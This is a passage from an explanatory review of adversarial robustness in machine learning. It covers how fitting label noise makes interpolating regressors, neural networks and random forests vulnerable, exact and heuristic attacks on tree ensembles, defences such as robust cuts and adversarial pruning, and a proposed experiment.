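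Without an attack, the singular-kernel estimator is almost as accurate as the smoothed estimator, and its error is less than a fifth of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule's. An adversary who can move the input by just over 1% of its range removes most of that advantage.

The smoother's error also doubles, but much of the increase is unavoidable because x³ − x is steep near the ends of the interval. Even the true function would have an error of about 0.06 at this radius.

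The two variants isolate the effect of fitting noise, because they differ from the smoother only at the training points. The looser tolerance is 1.3 standard deviations of the noise, so it changes the smoother's prediction at about one training point in five. The tighter tolerance changes the prediction at about two thirds of the training points, and the error under attack is then three times the smoother's.

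The results agree closely with the theory. At r = 0.05, an adversary can reach two training points on average. If the true function were constant, an exact interpolator would then have an expected squared error of at least 0.73, not far below the singular kernel's 0.827.

The network's results are less reliable because their standard errors, 0.822 without an attack and 2.155 with one, are nearly as large as the medians. This variability is consistent with the earlier finding that minimum-norm networks can overfit catastrophically in squared error.

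More data helped the smoother and harmed the singular-kernel estimator. These are the median errors in Case 2 at r = 0.1:

| Training points | Average number in reach | Smoother | Singular kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0.191 | 1.233 |
| 300 | 15 | 0.121 | 2.246 |

An interpolator's error under attack can grow as training points are added, an effect called the curse of sample size. If the true function were constant, an interpolator's expected squared error at the largest noise value within the attacker's reach would be about 1.2 with 80 points and 2.2 with 300. Fitted noise can therefore account for nearly all of the singular kernel's error.

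None of the six methods is a random forest, but the table's figures for 1-nearest neighbour also apply to Breiman's forest when there is one feature and every tree is fully grown on the whole sample. Each tree then has to separate all neighbouring training points and cuts midway between them, so the trees are identical and the forest is the 1-nearest-neighbour rule. The figures don't measure how much averaging over varied trees would help, because trees grown this way can differ only when there are at least two features.

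Having only one feature also makes the attack unusually powerful. With three independent, uniform features and the same relative radius, an adversary could reach an average of 0.04 training points out of 300, instead of 15.

### A network trained on fuel consumption

Peng and Yang then trained a network to predict miles per gallon on Auto MPG, a dataset of 392 cars. They randomly split the cars into 300 for training and 92 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. The network had three hidden layers and trained for up to 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

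The first set of runs used two features, weight and horsepower, each scaled from 0 to 1. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median error on unaltered test cars rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. When an adversary could change each feature by up to 0.1, the error rose from 1.313 to 3.042 over the same epochs. The standard error of prediction was lowest at epoch 30, and the error under attack was lowest at epoch 20 for both attack radii tested.

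The size of these increases is uncertain because the results varied widely by epoch 1,000. The standard errors of the two final medians were 0.253 and 1.213.

With all the predictors, which Peng and Yang count as seven features, both errors were lower and the error under attack rose less. The theory predicts a change in this direction. If the features were independent and uniform, an adversary could reach an average of 11 training cars with two features, but only 0.003 with seven. Real cars are much closer together, because heavy cars tend to have powerful engines.

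The experiment shows that a network can become much less robust while its ordinary accuracy hardly changes, but it does not establish that fitted noise is the cause. As training continues, the network may also become steeper where it fits no noise, which would help an adversary too. Training a second network on smoothed responses could separate the two effects, but the experiment did not include one.

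### Adding wrong labels

Experiments with classifiers can vary the noise directly by changing labels. Sanyal and colleagues built a toy problem from two MNIST images, a zero and a one. They made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels of one image or the other, then flipped a share of the labels. After training a network with four layers, they attacked it by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. The outcome depended on the variance of the pixel noise:

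- At 0.1, the examples of each digit were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels. Errors stayed low with and without an attack.
- At 0.3, the error under attack rose rapidly once the network began to fit wrong labels, while ordinary test error stayed very low.
- At 0.5, the network fitted every label. Ordinary test error rose, and the error under attack rose more.

Wrong labels in the training data were therefore not enough to make the network vulnerable. It also had to fit them.

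Sanyal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave random labels to a growing share of the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained one convolutional network on MNIST and three common types of network on CIFAR-10. In each case, the error under attack rose sharply with the share of random labels, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

They also plotted the toy network's internal representations, in which most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images whose wrong label matched the network's wrong prediction. This supports the idea that an attack moves an input towards a memorised error. But the attack cannot have reached the mislabelled image, because at a pixel-noise variance of 0.3, two noisy copies of the same digit almost always differ by more than a quarter of the range in at least one pixel. The network must therefore have extended the wrong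 label well beyond the training image.

In a small experiment, Paleka and Sanyal drew 50 points with three features, where the correct label depended only on the first and the third hardly varied. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with 1,000 hidden units until it fitted them all. In the three runs they show, a shift of 0.04 along the third feature could change the prediction for practically every input, although much less of the space lay within 0.04 of a mislabelled point. As in the linear example with many weak directions, the adversary could exploit a direction in which the training data hardly varied.

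Label noise is not the only cause of vulnerability. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the detailed classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and merged its predictions into broader classes. They trained another network directly on the broader classes. They added no wrong labels for either network, yet the first was more robust at every attack radius.

### Human mistakes and random errors

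Randomly flipped labels may do more harm than ordinary labelling mistakes. Paleka and Sanyal tested this with labels from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), for which three people labelled each CIFAR image. The majority label was wrong for about 9% of images in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100.

For comparison, Paleka and Sanyal mislabeled the same share of examples at random, and trained networks on each version of the data until the networks fitted every label.

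On both datasets, random label errors reduced robustness to attack more than human label errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The share of wrong labels that a network fits therefore does not determine how vulnerable it becomes.

Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to people's tendency to mislabel unusual images. As evidence, they use a memorisation score, which measures how much a network's performance on an image depends on having that image in the training set. Images that people had mislabelled scored higher than average.

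Another possible explanation is that human labelling mistakes are partly predictable. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* found that these mistakes depend on what an image looks like and that people often confuse similar classes. A network might then fit some of the mistakes by shifting the boundary between two classes, without memorising individual images.

*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) provides evidence against this alternative. It compared human labelling mistakes in CIFAR-10 with artificial ones that confused the same classes at the same rates. Low memorisation scores were less common among the human mistakes, so networks seem to memorise them more often. But the scores do not measure robustness, so they support only one step of the explanation.

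### When to stop training

Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so stopping training early can act as regularisation. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019), Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak prove that, under suitable conditions, a network stopped early can avoid fitting wrong labels on a constant fraction of its training data. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), networks typically took 18 epochs to fit clean labels and 113 to 122 to fit noisy ones.

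Sanyal and colleagues trained a toy network that had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones by iteration 20. By iteration 160 it had fitted both, and an adversarial attack produced many more adversarial examples than at iteration 20.

Ordinary accuracy can be a poor guide to when to stop training. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that training networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images past the point of lowest test loss could improve accuracy but made the networks significantly more vulnerable. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) also finds that vulnerability grows with the number of epochs on the Cora and CiteSeer datasets, and recommends stopping when accuracy under attack peaks. Like the Auto MPG runs, these comparisons vary training time rather than noise.

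Without an attack, stopping early may bring no benefit. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars with random labels. Small or shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the random labels, but large, deep networks performed best after fitting all of them.

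Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduce this behaviour in a model whose kernel behaves approximately like a spiky-smooth kernel with a linear smooth part. If the spiky part is too small, stopping early helps. When it is the best size, the interpolating fit has a lower test error than the fit at any earlier stopping time, for any kernel in the family they consider.

These results are for unaltered inputs, and the best stopping time may be earlier under attack, as it was for Auto MPG. Random forests are not trained in epochs, so the closest equivalent to early stopping is to stop splitting while the leaves still hold several points.

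### Overfitting during adversarial training

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) shows that when networks train on adversarially altered inputs, their test error under attack can rise late in training. On CIFAR-10, stopping earlier reduced this error from 31.1% to 28.4% for one Euclidean attack.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes this to noise that the training method itself creates. An altered image keeps its original label, even though the alteration may have changed how likely each label is to be correct. A network that fits these labels too closely is fitting noise, even if the original dataset had no wrong labels.

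Adversarial training can nevertheless make a network fit fewer of the wrong labels already in the data. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. Ordinary training fitted every label, while adversarial training failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of which were wrong. But if there were 50,000 training images, about 6,750 labels would have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network would still have fitted about 85% of the wrong ones.

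Avoiding memorisation can also reduce test accuracy, because some unusual training images have correct labels. When Sanyal and colleagues raised the Euclidean training radius from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered training images fell from 99.98% to 86.03%, and test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 81.62%. They matched some of the new test errors to similar, unusual training images that the network no longer fitted.

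With very little data, adversarial training can increase the error under attack. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) trained classifiers on 20 images from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, and attacked them by changing the illumination. Even with early stopping, the error under attack averaged 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training.

Large amounts of extra data can reduce overfitting during adversarial training. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), networks trained without generated images were most robust before epoch 90 of 400, while those trained with enough generated images were most robust at the end of training. This result is compatible with the curse of sample size, which concerns estimators that have to fit the noise.

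## Attacks on trained forests and on forests built to resist them

Most attacks on neural networks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input features to move the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest. This fails on a forest, whose prediction is constant within small boxes and jumps at their edges. The gradient is zero inside every box, so it doesn't show which edge to cross. An attacker who knows the trees can search their splits instead.

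The studies of trained forests in this section all concern classification. Most measure robustness by the shortest distance an input must move to change the predicted label. Unless stated otherwise, that distance is in the maximum norm, with every feature rescaled to between 0 and 1.

### Finding the shortest attack exactly

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a minimisation with linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Standard solvers can find the shortest distance and prove that no shorter one exists.

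Suppose a forest has two fully grown trees and predicts class 1 only if both vote for it:

- Tree A votes 0 if x₁ < 0.45. Otherwise it votes 1 if x₂ < 0.60, and 0 if not.
- Tree B votes 1 if x₂ ≥ 0.50. Otherwise it votes 0 if x₁ < 0.70, and 1 if not.

At the input (0.40, 0.40), both trees vote 0. The program has one 0–1 variable for each cut, equal to 1 if the altered input lies below that cut. Call them p₁ and p₂ for the cuts on x₁ at 0.45 and 0.70, and q₁ and q₂ for the cuts on x₂ at 0.50 and 0.60. It also has one variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input ends up there. The constraints are as follows:

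- A value below 0.45 is also below 0.70, so p₁ ≤ p₂. Likewise q₁ ≤ q₂.
- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, which must agree with the cuts. For example, the leaf where tree A votes 1 requires p₁ = 0 and q₂ = 1.
- Both active leaves must vote 1.

The program minimises the larger of the two changes,

0.30 − 0.05p₁ − 0.25p₂ for x₁ and 0.20 − 0.10q₁ − 0.10q₂ for x₂.

The solution is p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1, q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 1, which moves the input to (0.45, 0.50). The shortest distance is therefore 0.10. Moving x₁ alone by 0.05 changes only tree A's vote, and moving x₂ alone by 0.10 changes only tree B's.

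Large forests can make this program very slow to solve. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input receives a given label is NP-complete. In their proof, each tree represents one clause of a logical formula and outvotes all the others if its clause is false. Finding an input with the desired label is then equivalent to satisfying the formula.

### Searching over combinations of leaves

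Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) give up the guarantee in exchange for speed in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*. They describe an input by the leaf it reaches in each tree. In the example, only six of the nine pairs of leaves contain any inputs, and two of those six give class 1. A forest of 400 trees with 256 leaves each has up to 10^963 combinations, too many to list.

The attack starts from any altered input with the wrong prediction and moves it as close to the original as possible without changing which leaf it reaches in each tree. It then considers the valid combinations of leaves that differ in a single tree, picks the one closest to the original that still gives the wrong prediction, and repeats this until no such change shortens the distance.

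In the example, the attack might start at (0.90, 0.40). Without changing leaves, it can move to (0.70, 0.40), which is 0.30 from the original input. If it then switches to tree B's other leaf that votes 1, it can reach (0.45, 0.50). An attack that measures Euclidean distance and takes only small steps would stop at (0.70, 0.40), because every small step from there either loses tree B's vote or fails to shorten the distance.

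Zhang and colleagues tested their search on forests trained on nine datasets. The average distance it found was at most 17% above the exact one, and it ran between 8 and about 2,000 times faster. It did less well on boosted trees, which add up many small corrections made in sequence. On those trained on MNIST, its average distance was about twice the exact one. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, found a distance more than eight times the exact one, so a study that relied on it would have greatly overstated how robust these trees were.

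### How little an input has to change

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten twos from sixes in MNIST, then attacked 100 test images that every model had classified correctly. The forest of 80 trees had a test error of 0.20% and the boosted trees 0.25%, yet these two models were the easiest to fool, whether the attack minimised the number of altered pixels, their total change, the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any pixel. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel appeared the hardest to fool.

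The exact program finds the shortest attack on trees, linear models and a model built from several linear classifiers. For the neural network and the kernel machine, Kantchelian and colleagues used gradient descent, which can miss the shortest attack and so overstate a model's robustness. The comparison between the forest and the linear models does not have this problem. Fooling the linear models took larger changes, although their test error of 1.5% was several times the forest's.

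Later studies tested similar models. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reported an average shortest distance on the same two digits of 0.064 for boosted trees and 0.121 for a forest. Zhang and colleagues found an average of only 0.009, or about two of the 255 steps between black and white, for a forest trained on all ten digits. That forest was also much less accurate, classifying 90.7% of test images correctly.

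Noisy labels are an unlikely cause of this weakness. Kantchelian and colleagues chose MNIST partly because they considered it free of labelling errors. The closest two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, as noted earlier. A nearest-neighbour rule using the same norm would therefore fit every training image, and no change smaller than 0.368 to a training image could alter its prediction. Trees do not benefit from this gap because each cut tests only one pixel. If a tree cuts midway between black and the next shade of grey, a change of 0.002 is enough to cross it.

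Forests that smooth over many training points can also be vulnerable to small input changes. Zhang and colleagues also trained a forest on HIGGS, a dataset of 10.5 million simulated particle collisions. No tree had more than 256 leaves, so each leaf held about 33,000 training points on average. This forest was far from interpolating, but an average change of 0.006 was enough to alter its prediction.

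That figure is hard to interpret, because the forest classified only 70% of test cases correctly. If the two classes overlap heavily, even the best possible rule has many inputs close to its boundary. The shortest distance is measured to the nearest change of prediction, whether or not the new prediction is wrong. A small distance can therefore come from the true function, badly placed cuts or fitted noise.

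### Whether attacks end near training points

The theorems on label noise rely on moving an input onto a mislabelled training point. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes a similar attack, proposed by Yao-Yuan Yang, Cyrus Rashtchian, Yizhen Wang and Kamalika Chaudhuri. It searches only boxes that contain a training example of another class. The table compares it with the exact attack on boosted trees.

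| Dataset | Features | Average distance to a box with a training example of another class | Average shortest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.247 | 0.222 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.113 | 0.056 |
| Land cover | 54 | 0.086 | 0.028 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 0.099 | 0.004 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.983 | 0.014 |

Moving towards a training example is almost the best attack on the breast cancer data, but on MNIST it requires a change about 70 times larger than necessary. Attacks on the MNIST classifiers therefore succeed in boxes that contain no training example of the other class, whether correctly or incorrectly labelled.

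This agrees with the earlier finding that covering arguments cannot explain attacks on images. Label noise could still play a role, because a tree can apply a wrong label well beyond the mislabeled training point. The models here are boosted trees, and there is no equivalent comparison for forests.

### Attacks that make trees look robust

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how much the choice of attack matters. They trained forests and boosted trees to detect phishing sites and network intrusions, then used three attacks that need no access to the trees:

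- ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time very slightly.
- HopSkipJump searches for the boundary between predicted labels.
- Square Attack makes larger random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

Each feature could move by up to 0.3 of its standard deviation. The table gives accuracy averaged over all limits from 0 to 0.3.

| Data and model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
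|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing, boosted trees | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Intrusions (UNSW-NB15), forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| Intrusions (UNSW-NB15), boosted trees | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |

ZOO has almost no effect on the boosted phishing classifier, even with ten times as many steps, because its tiny test changes rarely cross a split threshold and the estimated gradient is close to zero. Square Attack easily fools the same classifier. The choice of attack also changes the ranking of the two models on the intrusion data, where the forest looks more robust than the boosted trees under HopSkipJump but less robust under Square Attack.

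Accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the best attack. Square Attack used only 150 queries per input, so the true figures may be even lower.

Many of the phishing features take only two or three values. After standardisation, the two values of a binary feature are at least two standard deviations apart, so an attack limited to changes of 0.3 cannot cross a cut midway between them. It can exploit such a feature only if the cut lies within 0.3 of one of the values. The position of the cuts may therefore explain part of the gap between the two phishing classifiers, whose accuracy without an attack is almost the same.

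### The forest that fell from 99.98% to 26.8%

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a forest that correctly classified 99.98% of 246,283 test records of network traffic. Its accuracy fell to 26.8% after an attack that moved each feature by 0.01 standard deviations.

Since a forest has no gradient, Raj and colleagues used only a neural network to calculate the changes, which were designed to fool that network. They then gave the altered records to the forest. The forest failed on these records, although the network still classified 95.5% of them correctly.

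Raj and colleagues conclude that cuts on single features make forests brittle. That may be right, but their results suggest a more specific failure, in which the attacked forest labelled almost every record benign. Its accuracy stayed between 26.6% and 28.0% under both attacks they tried and for changes up to ten times as large as the smallest. Benign traffic made up 26.9% of the test set, so a rule that labelled every record benign would have that accuracy and a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall across the classes, of 0.114. At the smallest change, the forest had an accuracy of 26.8% and a weighted F1 score of 0.116.

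It therefore looks as if the forest gave nearly every record the same label, probably benign. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by traffic type, in which the forest also fails to classify benign records correctly.

The collapse may be partly due to the features, which include the time of each record and a numerical code for its flow identifier. If attacks of one type took place in a single session, a tree can recognise them by the time alone. If the times have a standard deviation of one day, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations would move a record by about 14 minutes, perhaps out of the session. Raj and colleagues also rate the forest as unsuitable for data that shift without an attacker, a condition they simulated partly with random noise of similar size. Repeating the test without the time and the identifier would show how much of the collapse depends on them.

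The forest used the bootstrap, and Raj and colleagues tried settings that included trees of unlimited depth. The forest may well have fitted nearly every training label, but the experiment does not separate the effect of that fit from the effect of cuts that lie close to the data.

### Choosing cuts that an attacker cannot easily cross

A defence can change where the cuts lie without changing how well the trees fit. Suppose the training set contains the point (0.20, 0.50) with label 0 and the point (0.80, 0.51) with label 1. A cut at x₂ = 0.505 and a cut at x₁ = 0.50 both separate the two points, and ordinary tree training scores them equally. But a change of just over 0.005 in x₂ moves either point across the first cut, whereas crossing the second takes a change of about 0.30 in x₁. In a forest that tries one random feature at each cut, about half the trees would have to cut on x₂.

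Chen and colleagues therefore score each possible cut as if an adversary had moved every training point by up to ε in the most harmful way, and they choose the cut with the best score. Only points within ε of the cut can change sides. Finding the worst arrangement exactly would take too long, so their method for boosted trees checks four cases: no points move, all the points near the cut go left, all go right, or they all swap sides.

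This rule can also make a tree fit its data less closely. Suppose four training points have a single feature, with values 0.10, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.90, and responses 0, 0, 1 and 1. An ordinary regression tree cuts at 0.50 and fits every response. With ε = 0.05, an adversary can swap the two middle points, and then the cut at 0.50 no longer reduces the variance. The robust rule therefore cuts at 0.29 and 0.71, where no point is close enough to cross. The two middle points remain in one leaf, which predicts 0.5. No further cut has a positive worst-case score, so the tree stops splitting and misses both responses.

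The robust rule generally stops splitting a cell once it is at most ε wide along every feature. With 1,000 uniformly distributed points, one feature and ε = 0.05, such a cell holds about 50 points, and averaging over them removes most of the noise. With ten features, a tree can isolate nearly every point long before its cells are that narrow. In that case, the rule changes where the tree cuts, but the tree can still fit every label.

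The effect of a wrong label also depends on how far the mislabelled point is from its neighbours. If they lie within ε, no cut can reliably separate the point from them, and the tree tends not to fit the wrong label. If they are much farther away, the tree gives the wrong label the same margin as a correct one, which could make the error easier for an attacker to exploit.

The table shows results that Chen and colleagues obtained with the exact attack.

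| Model and data | Test accuracy, ordinary → robust cuts | Average shortest distance, ordinary → robust cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, breast cancer | 99.3% → 99.3% | 0.244 → 0.396 |
| Forest, diabetes | 76.0% → 75.3% | 0.072 → 0.154 |
| Forest, twos and sixes | 98.3% → 98.6% | 0.121 → 0.341 |
| Boosted trees, twos and sixes | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 |
| Boosted trees, RNA sequences | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |

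On the handwritten digits, robust cuts nearly tripled the forest's adversarial distance with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the original weakness came mainly from where the cuts were placed. On the RNA data, the boosted trees lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy and gained only modest robustness.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that, across four datasets, its method increased the average shortest distance to 3.52 times that of ordinary forests and 1.7 times that of forests trained by Chen and colleagues' method. But on one dataset, the resulting forest ranked a random positive case above a random negative one only 75% of the time.

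### Guaranteed robustness

An attack can show that a model is vulnerable, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, train boosted trees to have a guaranteed limit on their error under attack.

For trees with a single cut, the worst case can be calculated exactly, because each tree depends on one feature and the attacker's best change to each feature can be found separately. For deeper trees, adding up the most harmful leaf within reach in each tree gives a bound on the worst case. This bound may overstate the danger, because if one tree fails only when a feature rises and another only when it falls, no single input can make both fail. But if the total still favours the correct label, no attack within the radius can succeed.

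On MNIST, they guarantee an error of at most 12.5% when the attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the bound is 23.2% for changes of up to 0.1. On CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs, it is 74.7% for changes of up to about 0.03, so they cannot guarantee correct predictions for most images even when the changes are tiny.

Andriushchenko and Hein place candidate cuts just farther than ε from a training point. In a two-feature illustration, both the ordinary and the robust trees classify every training point correctly, but only the robust trees keep their boundary well away from the data. Trees can therefore become more robust on clean, well-separated data while still fitting it exactly.

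### Shallower trees and training on attacked inputs

Chen and colleagues found that boosted trees with ordinary cuts were much less robust on MNIST than those with robust cuts, at every depth and number of ordinary trees they tried. Limiting the depth of the ordinary trees, which makes them fit less noise, did not close the gap.

This experiment is weak evidence about interpolation. Each boosted tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, so a long sequence of shallow trees can still fit the training data closely. MNIST also has few wrong labels to fit. The experiment shows that limiting depth doesn't fix badly placed cuts, but not whether larger leaves would make a forest more robust on noisy data.

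Another defence adds attacked inputs to the training data. Kantchelian and colleagues did this at every round of boosting, allowing each attack to change at most 28 of the 784 pixels. The final model became very hard to fool by changing a few pixels, and its test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%. But it became easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels.

Rajhans and Khawarev enlarged the training set by a quarter with examples altered by Square Attack. Average accuracy under that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755 for the boosted trees on the phishing data, and from 0.184 to 0.340 for the forest on the UNSW-NB15 intrusion data. The forest's accuracy on the phishing data fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.720, although two evaluations of the original forest differed by about half that drop.

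This defence moves the cuts but does not remove fitted noise. Each altered copy keeps its original's label, so a wrong label gains more support and covers a wider area.

### Removing training points or dividing the features

Yang and colleagues also proposed adversarial pruning, a defence that targets wrong labels more directly. It deletes the fewest training points needed to leave any two points with different labels at least 2r apart. An ordinary classifier then trains on the remaining points. It may fit all their labels exactly, but it no longer interpolates the original data.

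Pruning can help in the earlier simulation on the unit square, where the correct label is the same everywhere and 80 of the 400 training points are mislabelled. For r = 0.05, a mislabelled point away from the edges has about ten correctly labelled points within 0.1, so resolving the conflicts by deleting the mislabelled point takes far fewer deletions than removing its neighbours. Pruning should therefore remove all or nearly all of the mislabelled points. If it removes them all, the forest predicts the correct label everywhere, so no attack can succeed.

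Pruning has limits even in classification. It deletes correctly labelled points near a genuine boundary between classes, and it keeps a wrong label that has no neighbours within 2r. It also does not control where the trees cut. The points (0.20, 0.50) and (0.80, 0.51) are 0.60 apart and would both survive pruning at r = 0.1, but a tree could still separate them at x₂ = 0.505, only 0.005 from each point. Pruning has no obvious equivalent for regression, because nearly every pair of neighbouring points has different responses, and deleting a few points cannot remove the conflict.

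Feature partitioning defends against an attacker who can change only a few features but by any amount. It divides the features into groups, and each tree uses a single group. With five groups and one tree for each, an attacker who changes two features can affect at most two trees. If all five trees were right before the attack, the other three still form a correct majority.

Partitioning works without reducing the fit to noise or moving the cuts away from the data. Each tree can be fully grown on the whole sample, so the forest can interpolate. With continuous features, an attacker who can change only two of many features can almost never reach a mislabelled training point exactly. But partitioning gives no guarantee against an attacker who can change every feature slightly, because every tree is then open to attack.

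### The comparison that is missing

None of the five studies that attacked forests and describe their settings clearly tests an interpolating forest:

| Study | Training data for each tree | Limit on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Kantchelian and colleagues | not stated | 22 |
| Chen and colleagues | half of the sample | 4 to 6 for ordinary forests |
| Zhang and colleagues | 80% of the sample | 4 to 8 |
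| Rajhans and Khawarev | not stated | 8 or 12 |
| Raj and colleagues | bootstrap | 20, 30 or none |

None of these studies added wrong labels or attacked a regression forest. Chen and colleagues' rule for boosted trees can use squared error, but they tested it only on classification. The studies show that forests can be easy to fool and that better-placed cuts help, but they do not measure how much of the weakness comes from fitting noise.

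No published study appears to attack the same forest with and without interpolation. Such an experiment would be fairly simple with simulated data, where the true function is known:

1. Draw 1,000 training points with three features and noisy responses. Grow a forest without the bootstrap, with one random feature at each cut and one point in each leaf.
2. Copy the forest and keep all its cuts, but replace each noisy response in the leaves with the true function's value at that training point.
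3. Make further versions with the bootstrap, with small subsamples and with at least five points in each leaf.
4. Attack every version at the same fresh inputs and radii, and repeat the experiment at several noise levels.

The exact program needs only a small change for regression. It finds the forest's highest and lowest predictions within the radius instead of minimising the distance. Whichever prediction is farther from the true value at the original input gives the error under attack.

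The forests in steps 1 and 2 have identical cuts, so any difference in their errors comes from the noise in the leaves. If the true function is constant, the copy makes no errors, while the bound for interpolating estimators implies that the original forest has an expected squared error of at least 0.85σ² at a radius of 0.05. If the function varies, the copy would also show how much error the cuts cause on their own.

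Comparing the original forest with the versions in step 3 would measure how much robustness smoothing adds. The leverage calculation gives only lower bounds on the error that remains after smoothing. A version with robust cuts but one point per leaf would show whether moving the cuts helps when the responses are noisy.
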